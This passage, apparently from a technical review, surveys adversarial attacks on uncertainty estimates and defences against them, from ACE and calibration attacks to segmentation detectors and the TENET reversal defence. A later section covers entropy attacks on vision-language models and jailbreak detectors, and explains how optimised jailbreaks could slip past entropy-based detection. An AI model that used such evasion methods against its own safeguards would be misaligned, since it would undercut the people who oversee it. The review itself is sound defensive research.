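with a minus sign if the prediction is right and a plus sign if it is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. Correct predictions therefore move towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and errors move away from it.

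The attack needs smaller changes to the input than one that has to push it across the decision boundary. Unlike ordinary minimal attacks, it doesn't leave errors looking uncertain. Its main limitation is that the attacker has to know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to judge this, or ignoring whether predictions are right. An attacker taking the second approach to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it predicts "approve" and lower it whenever it predicts "reject".

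They measured the damage using selective prediction, where a system answers only when it is confident enough. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. Averaging selective risk over all coverages gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The table shows AURC for ImageNet classifiers that use softmax confidence, with ε = 0.005 on a 0–1 scale. The black-box attacker used ten ResNet-50 networks as surrogates.

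| Network | No attack | Black-box | White-box | Random ranking | Worst possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 62.5% | 28.2% | 63.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 6.7% | 21.0% | 52.2% | 22.9% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 8.1% | 20.8% | 57.2% | 26.5% | 61.7% |

The last two columns follow from each network's ordinary error rate, $e$. A random ranking has an expected AURC of $e$. The worst ranking puts every error ahead of every correct answer, which gives an AURC of $e(1-\ln e)$. The white-box attack came close to this worst case on EfficientNet-B0, where almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The black-box attack was much weaker on networks unlike its surrogates, although with ε = 0.05 it made all their rankings worse than random.

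Some of the smallest image changes may be lost in practice. With ε = 0.0005, the white-box attack raised EfficientNet's AURC from 6.9% to 29.2%, but it changed pixel values by only about an eighth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Saving the image in that format would remove the changes.

### Ensembles, dropout and a trained selector

ACE also succeeded against more elaborate measures of uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv found that a white-box attack with ε = 0.0005 raised the AURC of a single ResNet-50 to 26.9%, but raised that of a ten-model ensemble to only 13.4%. With ε = 0.005, the ensemble's AURC reached 51.1%, and its advantage over the single model had nearly disappeared.

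Attacking ordinary softmax confidence, with dropout off, can disrupt a ranking based on dropout variance more than attacking the variance directly. On VGG16, with predictions ranked by their variance across ten dropout passes, the direct attack raised the AURC from 11.2% to 41.5%, while the softmax attack raised it to 56.6%. A suspected reason is that softmax confidence gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner had similarly found that they could evade a variance detector more easily by leaving the variance out of their objective.

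SelectiveNet is a network with a separate output trained to decide when to abstain. On CIFAR-10, one version answered 64.8% of the test images and made errors on 0.12% of those. Under attack at the same coverage, the error rate rose to 7.96%, or about 516 errors in 6,480 answers. The network misclassified about 517 of the 10,000 test images in total, so under attack it abstained on almost none of the images it got wrong.

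### Lowering uncertainty without knowing the answer

Ledda and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to know the true labels. They point out that an uncertainty estimate has no true value to compare it with, so they define a successful attack as one that breaks the statistical link between uncertainty and error. The attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\; \gamma\,U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p < \epsilon$$

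Setting γ = 1 gives an overconfidence attack, which lowers uncertainty and threatens the system's integrity because people accept predictions they should have checked. Setting γ = −1 gives an underconfidence attack, which threatens availability because people stop using the predictions. The experiments covered only overconfidence, and the attacker had full access to the model.

The most effective version, the stabilizing attack, raises the probability of the class that the model already predicts. It minimises $-\log \bar p_{\hat y}(x+\delta)$, where $\hat y$ is that class and $\bar p$ is the average over sampled models. This is usually easier than causing a confident error. In a two-class logistic model, an input with a score of 1 has an entropy of 0.58 nats. Moving the score to 3 lowers the entropy to 0.19 nats and keeps the label. To reach the same entropy with the other label, the attack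 has to move the score to −3, which is twice as far.

Ledda and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 600 images from that dataset and 900 from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Every prediction on the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images is wrong, so the attacker only has to make the network certain of those predictions. Without an attack, dropout networks and ensembles both tended to reject the unfamiliar images first. When the stabilizing attack changed those images by up to 8/255, both rejected the familiar images first.

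The two research groups disagree about ensembles, but they made different comparisons. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resistant than single networks. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with dropout, and call ensembles the least robust method they tested and dropout the most robust. One likely reason for the second result is that an ensemble's members are fixed, so an attacker can optimise against exactly the networks the defender will use. But part of the evidence for their ranking is that ensemble variance fell to about $10^{-6}$ while dropout variance fell to about $10^{-4}$, and these absolute values are a poor guide to which inputs a system would reject.

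### Attacks on calibration

A model is calibrated if its predictions are right as often as its confidence implies, so about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) proposes four attacks that make this gap large without changing the predicted labels. One raises confidence on every input and another lowers it. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does. The last attack gives each input a random confidence target, which does less damage but is harder to notice because the confidence values look more natural.

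If a two-class model is 90% accurate, an attacker who raises every confidence to 100% produces an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.10, because 90% of the predictions are correct. Lowering every confidence to just above 50% gives an ECE of 0.40. Giving the correct predictions 50% confidence and the wrong ones 100% gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

Calibration and ranking can fail separately. If an attack subtracts the same amount from every confidence score, the quota rule still refers the same cases, but a lender who uses the probabilities to set interest rates would charge the wrong rates. Obadinma tested the attacks in white-box and black-box settings and found that both existing defences and new ones designed for these attacks had significant limitations.

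### Attacks on a whole predictive distribution

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) generalizes these attacks. A Bayesian model outputs a distribution $\pi(y\mid x,D)$ over the answer $y$, given the input $x$ and the training data $D$. The attacker can target either one summary of this distribution or the whole distribution.

The first kind of attack targets any quantity that is an average over the distribution, $\mu(x') = \mathbb{E}[g(x',y)]$, such as the predicted mean or an expected profit. The attacker picks a target $G^*$ and minimises $\|\mu(x')-G^*\|^2$, whose gradient is

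$$2\,\big(\mu(x')-G^*\big)^\top\nabla_{x'}\mu(x')$$

Both factors are averages that the attacker can only estimate from random samples. Using the same sample for both would generally bias the estimate of their product, so Arce and colleagues draw a separate sample for each.

In the second kind of attack, the attacker chooses an entire target distribution, $\pi_A$, and minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi(\cdot\mid x',D))$. For a classifier, a uniform target raises uncertainty. A target that gives the predicted class a probability of 1 reduces the objective to $-\log\bar p_{\hat y}$, which is the objective of the stabilizing attack. The gradient contains a ratio of two averages, and estimating this ratio with finite samples introduces bias. Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a multilevel Monte Carlo correction.

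The framework also covers regression, including a case that is hard to attack. In a Bayesian linear model with two inputs, the predictive variance is $x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x+\sigma^2$. The noise, $\sigma^2$, is the same everywhere, so the attacker can change only the first term, which shrinks as the training set grows. With 700 training points drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma^2 = 1$, an input would have to lie about 46 units from the centre to quadruple the variance, while nearly all the data lie within 3. With only ten data points, Arce and colleagues could raise the variance by moving inputs away from the data. Classifiers lack this protection because their aleatoric uncertainty also varies between inputs.

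### Digits and letters

The main classification test used a small Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained on MNIST digits. Arce and colleagues compared its predictive entropy on MNIST test images and on notMNIST, a collection of images of the letters A to J. The network was much less certain about the letters, so a system could reject them for their high entropy.

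The attacks raised entropy on the digits and lowered it on the letters. An $L_2$ change of 0.5 was enough to make predictions on the digits highly uncertain. Lowering entropy on the letters was harder, but a change of the same size nearly removed the difference in entropy between the two datasets.

They then mixed equal numbers of digits and letters and kept only the predictions with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, this selected mostly digits and gave high accuracy, but under attack accuracy fell sharply however many images they kept. Attacking the whole distribution raised entropy on the digits more than attacking a single summary of it did, while the two attacks performed similarly on the letters. Results from a network this small are weak evidence about larger ones, though the earlier ImageNet results are consistent with them.

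Attackers with partial knowledge had mixed success. In a regression task on wine quality, not knowing the network's architecture made little difference. But in the linear model, an attacker with different training data and a different prior could not raise the predictive variance at any budget tried.

### The argument that adversarial training helps

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training on attacked images should also limit how far an attacker can move the uncertainty, so defenders may not need a special defence against these attacks. They measure this movement with the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy the attacker can reach for an input within the budget.

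Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. Suppose the true probability of class A for some input is $z$. Ordinary training minimises its loss when the network's probability, α, equals $z$. In adversarial training, an attacker lowers the probability of whichever class is correct by β, so the loss becomes

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

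$$\alpha = z-\beta(2z-1)$$

This probability is closer to one half than $z$ is, so adversarial training makes networks underconfident. For $z = 0.9$ and β = 0.2, the network gives class A a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy of its prediction rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes both kinds of attack harder. An overconfidence attack has to lower entropy by more, because entropy starts higher. An underconfidence attack can't reach maximum entropy without reaching the decision boundary, which is harder to do after adversarial training.

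Neither conclusion guarantees a small span. In the example, the attacker can still move the probability by 0.2 in either direction, to anywhere between 0.54 and 0.94. Entropy then ranges from 0.69 to 0.23 nats, a span of two thirds of the maximum, while the label stays the same. The protection depends on adversarial training making β small, which the theorem neither assumes nor proves.

### Tests on 23 robust networks

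Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks. They attacked 8,000 images from each dataset with 150 steps of PGD, using budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows some of the results. Robust accuracy is accuracy under attacks that try to change the label. The maximum possible span is 2.30 nats on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 nats on ImageNet.

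| Network | Data | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli 2022, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 |
| Peng 2023, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 |
| Engstrom 2019, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.82 |
| Xu 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 |
| Liu 2023, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.35 |
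| Engstrom 2019, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.27 |

Robust accuracy only roughly predicts the span. Xu's network resists label changes better than Addepalli's, but its span is nearly three times as large. Another network had a span of 0.15, even smaller than Addepalli's, but Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable because the network's architecture is known to give attackers misleading gradients.

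A small span doesn't make an uncertainty score useful. A network that gave every input the same entropy would have a span of zero, but a reviewer couldn't use that entropy to decide which cases to check. Addepalli's network has one of the highest entropies on clean images, which may partly explain its small span. Four of the other networks with small spans had clean entropies between about 0.6 and 1.8 nats, so an average span of 0.35 to 0.38 still covers nearly a third of that range.

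Underconfidence also causes problems before any attack. On clean images, one CIFAR-10 network was right 92% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 60%. A threshold set for an ordinary network would refer far too many of this network's cases. The overconfidence attack brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. On ImageNet, however, the same attack made four of the eight networks overconfident.

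Ledda and colleagues also mixed unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images with the CIFAR-10 ones and lowered the predictive entropy of the unfamiliar images. For five of the six networks tested, the AUC for recognising the unfamiliar images fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68, a loss of about half of their advantage over guessing. The AUC for the sixth network, Xu's, fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so its predictions were usually more certain for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

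The preprint's tables include no ordinary network for comparison. Its claim that undefended models fail completely relies on the group's 2023 experiments, which used other networks and uncertainty measures. Galil and El-Yaniv had compared an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet with a version trained partly on adversarial examples. With ε = 0.0005, the white-box attack raised the AURC to 29.2% for the ordinary network and 14.5% for the adversarially trained one. With ε = 0.005, it raised the AURC to 55.3% and 57.0%, respectively. Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training brings no significant gain, although it clearly helped at the smaller ε. Their comparison was also a weak test of Ledda and colleagues' claim, because that form of training aims mainly to improve recognition of ordinary images.

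Ledda and colleagues published a revised version in *Pattern Recognition* in October 2025. Its theory and main tests still concern the entropy of single networks. The RobustBench models have no sampled weights, so the tests can't show whether adversarial training would also protect mutual information or softmax variance.

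## Uncertainty per pixel and per token

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, so its uncertainty is a single number. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so their uncertainty forms a map or a sequence. An attacker can choose which of these predictions to target, and a defender can look at where the uncertainty changed as well as by how much.

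### Detecting attacks on segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. An image of 512 by 1,024 pixels requires 524,288 predictions. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, reduce them to a short list of features. For each pixel, they compute the entropy and two other measures based on the two highest class probabilities, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$:

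$$V=1-p_{(1)},\qquad M=1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}$$

All three are high when the network's prediction is uncertain. The detector averages each one over the image. It also uses the average probability of each class, which roughly measures how much of the scene the network labels as road, sky and so on. With the 19 classes usual for street scenes, this gives 22 features.

To detect attacks, Maag and Fischer tried a threshold on average entropy, two outlier detectors trained only on clean images, and a logistic classifier. They trained the classifier on clean images and on images altered by a weak BIM attack that pushed each pixel's prediction towards the least likely class, then tested it on other attacks.

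The main tests used DeepLabv3+ and HRNet networks on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, and DeepLabv3+ on Pascal VOC, which shows people, animals, vehicles and household objects. Two of the attacks, FGSM and BIM, changed each pixel value by at most 4, 8 or 16 on the 0–255 scale. A third makes the network output the segmentation of a different image, and a fourth removes pedestrians from the output. A patch attack, which alters only a small rectangle of the image, targeted two other networks, BiSeNet and DDRNet.

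The logistic classifier's accuracy reached 100% in some tests. On DeepLabv3+ it detected the pedestrian-removing attack with 96.89% accuracy, even though the network mislabeled only about 15% of pixels under that attack, compared with 6.84% on clean images. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of 40 thresholds for each test, while a defender has to choose a threshold before knowing the attack.

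Untargeted BIM was harder to detect, even though it was a strong attack. It often gave large areas the same wrong label, with low entropy except at their edges, much as long attacks on classifiers end in confident errors. Maag and Fischer note that a defender could look for unusually low average entropy. A logistic classifier is poorly suited to this because it gives each feature a single weight. If it learns from a targeted attack to flag high entropy, it will tend to treat low entropy as a sign of a clean image.

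In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) extended the tests to five networks, including two transformers, and reported an average accuracy of 89.36%, again at the best threshold. They also gave the whole entropy map to a small neural network, but this brought no consistent gain, and on the transformers the logistic classifier with averaged features did better. In principle the full map should help against local attacks, since raising entropy by 1 nat on 1% of the pixels raises the average by only 0.01 nats.

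Detection was weaker in an independent test with one threshold for all attacks. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) attacked a SegFormer network on Cityscapes. Their own detector replaces the usual class outputs with a string of bits, and the strings for any two classes differ in half their positions. The network predicts each bit separately, and the detector measures how far the result is from any valid mixture of classes. The table shows AUCs over budgets from 1 to 16. The universal attack comes from Metzen and colleagues (2017).

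| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Universal attack | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Bit strings | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Görnhardt and colleagues also tested a detector by Maag and her co-authors. The detector, trained on entropy maps of clean and FGSM images, scored 0.75 overall. It did best on FGSM and fell behind on the other attacks. The overall scores count noisy images as positives, whereas Feinman and colleagues counted them as negatives, so a detector that ignores harmless noise scores lower here. Even so, average entropy scored 0.45 against the universal attack, slightly worse than guessing.

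A defender can also flag parts of an image. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) proposes marking the cells of a self-driving car's map where dropout variance is unusually high, so the car can check those areas with another sensor.

### Weighting the attack by uncertainty

An ordinary attack on a segmentation network adds up the loss over all pixels. This spends much of the effort on pixels that are already wrong, because the gradient of the loss grows as the true class becomes less likely. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, propose two remedies. One multiplies each pixel's loss $L_z$ by an exponential of its entropy $E_z$:

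$$L^E=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z} e^{E_z}L_z$$

where $Z$ is the set of pixels. The other, $L^0$, drops a pixel from the sum if the network mislabels it with a probability of at least 75%. The cut-off is high because a pixel that is only barely wrong could slip back into its correct class while the attack works on its neighbours.

The table compares the remedies in a two-class model by the size of the loss gradient with respect to one pixel's score, with the weights treated as constants.

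| Probability of the true class | Ordinary loss | Entropy-weighted loss, $L^E$ | Loss with cut-off, $L^0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 0 |

Entropy weighting gives more weight to pixels near the decision boundary, but a confident error still counts about 20 times as much as a confident correct prediction. The cut-off removes the confident errors. This fits the results, in which $L^0$ generally beat $L^E$ and combining the two brought no further gain.

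The tests used DeepLabv3+ and BiSeNet on Cityscapes, and DeepLabv3+ and PSPNet on Pascal VOC. Weighting improved FGSM and BIM, but it helped PGD most, raising the share of mislabelled pixels by up to 62.5 percentage points. Unweighted PGD had done badly on Cityscapes because it either gave the whole image one wrong class or changed few pixels. The gain is limited evidence about small perturbations, because the paper lists PGD's budget as 1 without giving the pixel scale, and on a 0–1 scale that budget would allow any change.

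The weighting adds almost no computing time. On DeepLabv3+ and Cityscapes, weighted BIM with a budget of 16 took 3.07 seconds per image and did about as well as ALMA prox, a specialised segmentation attack that took 64.75 seconds. ALMA prox already mislabelled over 99% of pixels, so weighting could hardly improve it.

Maag and Fischer also compared $L^0$ with an earlier scheme that gives more weight to pixels with a small certified radius, the distance within which no change can alter the label. On PSPNet, $L^0$ raised the share of mislabelled pixels from 59.92% to 86.54% under an $L_2$ budget and from 82.50% to 99.69% under a maximum-norm budget. The earlier scheme also made the attack take about 1.4 times as long.

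Uncertainty can also guide which region to attack. *OmniPatch* (2026) averages entropy over all the pixels of each class in a dataset and aims an adversarial patch at the class with the highest average.

### The detector against the weighted attack

None of the three papers by Maag and her co-authors tests the detector on the weighted attack. The 2024 study describes the attack but doesn't run it.

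Given the two mechanisms, the cut-off should make detection easier. Ordinary BIM keeps pushing wrong pixels until their entropy is low, while $L^0$ stops pushing a pixel once the wrong class reaches 75% probability. With 19 classes, a pixel at exactly 75% has an entropy between 0.56 and 1.28 nats, compared with at most 0.08 at 99%. If many pixels stop near the cut-off, average entropy will be high and a simple entropy threshold should detect the attack. $L^E$ has no cut-off, so it should end in confident errors, much like ordinary BIM.

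There is some reason to doubt the prediction for $L^0$. The perturbation that imposes another image's segmentation also ignores pixels once they reach the desired class with 75% confidence, and Maag and colleagues found it harder to detect than two other attacks that impose a segmentation. The confidence at those pixels can still rise well above 75% because the attack keeps changing the image around them.

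An attacker who knew about the detector could also adjust the cut-off until average entropy matched that of clean images, much as κ controls confidence in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attacker could also match the average by raising entropy in one part of the image and lowering it in another. The average class probabilities would still reveal an attack that relabelled most of the scene, but they might barely change if the attack removed one distant pedestrian. Maag and Fischer assume that the detector stays secret or that nobody attacks it.

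### Three quantities in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of that distribution can be high just because several wordings would be acceptable. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty about the answer's meaning instead. The user samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy over the groups. If nine of ten answers name Canberra in different words and one names Sydney, semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this method requires several runs and a second model to compare the answers.

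A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions.

Perplexity measures how improbable the prompt is. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

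In 2023, defenders used perplexity filters against automated attacks that added strings of nonsense to a prompt. Attacks written in fluent language have ordinary perplexity, so they get past these filters. Perplexity also does not directly measure the model's uncertainty about its answer.

### Images that raise the entropy of the output

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and produce text. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025) used PGD to alter a screenshot of a website, which raised the average entropy of the first output token across several open models. They report the entropy as a multiple of its value for the clean image or for one with random noise, whichever is higher. They suggest that website owners could use such images to keep AI agents out.

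Unlimited changes to the pixels raised entropy to 5.08 times the baseline on average over four models. A square patch covering about 9% of the image raised it to 3.05 times the baseline, and changes too small to see (ε = 0.01 on a 0–1 scale) raised it to 2.30 times. On models left out of the optimisation, the ratio reached 1.65 with unlimited changes and was at most 1.13 with changes too small to see.

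The unlimited images also led several commercial models, including GPT-5.1, to describe scenes that weren't there, while Gemini 3.0 identified the image as static or noise. The invisible changes had no effect on any commercial model. So the attack works on unseen models only when the change is obvious, and such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. High entropy at the first token doesn't guarantee a hesitant answer. The white-box attacks that raised entropy most tended to produce repetitive nonsense, but smaller rises often accompanied confident descriptions of objects that didn't exist.

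*Few Tokens Matter* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) targets the steps where the model is least certain, whereas an earlier attack raised entropy at every step. The study took captions that three open models wrote for clean photographs, selected the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and used PGD with ε = 8/255 to raise entropy only at those tokens. This damaged the captions more than raising entropy at every token. The likely reason is similar to the one for weighting uncertain pixels: a small perturbation can change a close choice between two tokens. In a caption, that change also affects everything the model writes afterwards.

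Only about 2% of the attacked captions remained both accurate and safe. An automated judge built on GPT-4o labelled content in 35% to 49% of them as harmful, such as violence or sexual material, although the attack was not designed to produce it. When the researchers kept the text written so far but replaced the attacked image with a clean one, the harmful share fell but generally stayed above its normal level, so part of the effect came from the text already written.

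In a test on 100 images, attacks made for one model produced harmful captions on another 13% to 21% of the time, compared with 36% to 48% on the original model. A later version of the paper, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), limits the claim about high-entropy tokens to the open models it evaluated.

### Detecting jailbreaks from output confidence

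A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. It needn't be a small change to a harmless prompt, so it isn't always an adversarial example. The evidence that uncertainty reveals jailbreaks is still limited, and consists largely of differences between groups of prompts.

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher entropy in the first output tokens for attacked prompts than for ordinary ones. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses the probability of the most likely first token, after placing an instruction to answer affirmatively before the prompt and rescaling the model's scores. On Llama 7B, the instruction raised confidence on ordinary prompts but had little effect on jailbreaks, which made the difference in confidence easier to detect.

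*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) studies how entropy changes along the prompt. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy was similar for safe prompts and jailbreaks, but it followed a steadier trend in jailbreaks. Kendall's τ measures this trend as the share of position pairs where entropy rises minus the share where it falls. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 1, 4, 2 have the same average, but τ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

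Uncertainty in the first output tokens may not help detect stronger attacks. Many automated jailbreaks search for a prompt that makes a chosen opening to the answer as probable as possible. The better the search succeeds, the closer the first token's probability is to 1 and the lower the entropy. A detector that flags high-entropy openings would then mainly catch attacks that barely worked.

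## Defences that combine the two uses

In 2022, Tuna and colleagues published a defence based on their earlier suggestion to restore a suspect input by lowering the model's uncertainty about it. Other researchers have borrowed attackers' methods to choose training data, to estimate what an input looked like before an attack, and to search for networks that give different predictions for the same input.

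### Moving an input towards lower uncertainty

In *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) use epistemic uncertainty for both attack and defence. Their attack combines it with the loss, much like their earlier hybrid attack. Their defence, uncertainty reversal, slightly changes an input to lower the network's uncertainty, then classifies the result. They reason that a network is least uncertain near its training data, so lowering the uncertainty should return the input to its original class. They designed the defence for attacks such as DeepFool that stop near the decision boundary, and report a worst-case success rate of about 95%.

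A follow-up by Tuna and colleagues (2023), *TENET*, sets out the procedure. The defender doesn't know which images are adversarial, so every image goes through it. If $\hat y$ is the label the network first gives, each step goes as follows:

1. With dropout off, compute the gradient of the loss $\ell(x,\hat y)$ for that label.
2. With dropout on, compute the gradient of the uncertainty $U$ from 50 passes.
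3. Leave alone every pixel where the two gradients agree.
4. Move the other pixels by α in the direction that lowers $U$, and clip the result to a small budget.
5. Stop if the label has changed.

The published pseudocode checks whether the gradients are equal, but the intended check is presumably whether their signs are equal, since two real-valued gradients would almost never match exactly. The filter is meant to avoid reinforcing an error. If $\hat y$ is wrong, a change that lowers the loss for $\hat y$ increases the network's confidence in the wrong prediction.

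### Short of the peak and beyond it

In the two-class model, reversal can work when the attacked image's score lies between the boundary at zero and the score where the softmax variance peaks. In the earlier example, where the spread of the sampled scores grew by 22% for each unit that the average score fell, the peak is at −0.41. Lowering the variance of an attacked image at −0.2 therefore pushes its score back above zero and restores the label, but an image at −1 is beyond the peak, so lowering its variance pushes it further into the wrong class.

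The filter prevents this second outcome, but the image stays misclassified. Beyond the peak, any change that lowers the variance also lowers the loss for the wrong label, so the filter changes no pixels. If the peak is on the correct side of the boundary, reversal can't correct any errors, and it may push a correctly classified image that lies between the boundary and the peak into the wrong class.

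*TENET* provides some evidence about where the peak lies in real networks. On an ordinary FashionMNIST network, reversal without the filter undid 83% of the successful DeepFool attacks under the maximum norm, 78% under the $L_2$ norm, and 89% of the successful Carlini-Wagner attacks with κ = 0. So for most of these images, uncertainty fell in the direction of the original class. With the filter, almost none of the attacks still succeeded.

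*TENET* also replaces the variance with the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty. This ratio had been the least reliable score in the group's earlier detector. In the two-class model, the variance contains the factor $(p(1-p))^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. Dividing by the aleatoric part, $p(1-p)$, cancels one of the factors that keep the peak near the boundary. The peak moves from −0.41 to −0.85, which doubles the range of scores from which reversal can recover an image.

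This may be why the ratio did better on MNIST. BIM succeeded on 38.9% of images without a defence, 31.5% with reversal based on variance and 20.5% with the ratio. Using the ratio for the predicted class alone, instead of the average over classes, lowered this to 18.2%.

### A small attack on the current label

The filter has a consequence that *TENET* doesn't discuss. A pixel moves only if the direction that lowers $U$ is also the direction that raises the loss for $\hat y$. The whole step can therefore be rewritten without the gradient of $U$, except in the choice of pixels:

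$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\, m_t \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_t,\hat y))\big)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for the pixels that move and 0 for the rest. This is BIM restricted to some of the pixels and used against whatever label the network currently gives. It changes wrong labels near the decision boundary because a small attack can change almost any label there.

Correct labels near the boundary are at risk for the same reason. Reversal lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.1% to 98.9% on MNIST, from 92.6% to 90.2% on FashionMNIST and from 79.4% to 77.8% on CIFAR-10. These are net drops, so the number of correct labels lost may be larger.

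The natural control is plain BIM run against the current label with the same budget. Random noise would be another, since Yu and colleagues found that it strongly changes the network's output on images near the boundary. *TENET* reports neither, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from uncertainty. Uncertainty may mainly limit how many pixels change, which would spare some clean images.

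### Which attacks reversal undoes

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after reversal with the ratio for the predicted class. The attackers used maximum-norm budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. The last column is for a network trained with defensive distillation.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
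|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.3 → 5.8 | 62.9 → 59.3 | 4.2 → 4.2 |
| BIM | 38.9 → 18.2 | 77.9 → 77.6 | 4.2 → 4.2 |
| PGD | 35.3 → 16.7 | 76.4 → 75.9 | 4.6 → 4.6 |
| DeepFool, maximum norm | 21.6 → 0.0 | 76.2 → 0.3 | 77.9 → 0.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 67.6 → 0.0 | 78.3 → 4.2 | 79.7 → 0.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, high κ | 21.3 → 7.2 | 74.4 → 72.5 | 79.7 → 1.9 |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, reversal undid nearly all the DeepFool attacks but less than 1% of the BIM and PGD attacks. The original version, based on variance, had the same weakness when *TENET* reran it. The "worst case" in the 95% claim therefore seems to mean the worst result among attacks that stop near the boundary.

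Along with the position of the peak, the small reversal budget also contributed to the failures. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.2/255, a twentieth of the attacker's, so reversal couldn't have undone most of a full-sized change even if every pixel had moved the right way. On MNIST the reversal budget was a fifth of the attacker's, and reversal undid about half the BIM attacks. A larger budget might recover more attacked images but would also overturn more correct labels.

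### Defensive distillation

*TENET* tries to fix this by changing the network. In defensive distillation, a first network learns with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature, which makes its probabilities less extreme. A second network then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The temperature goes back to 1 when the second network classifies new images. The training temperature was 20 on MNIST and 100 on the other two datasets.

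The second network's probabilities are extreme almost everywhere. If one of two classes leads by 0.1 after the logits are divided by 100, its raw lead is 10, and at a temperature of 1 it gets a probability of 99.995%. The gradient of the probability almost vanishes there, so attacks that follow the gradient of the loss get little useful signal. BIM's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.9% to 4.2% before any reversal.

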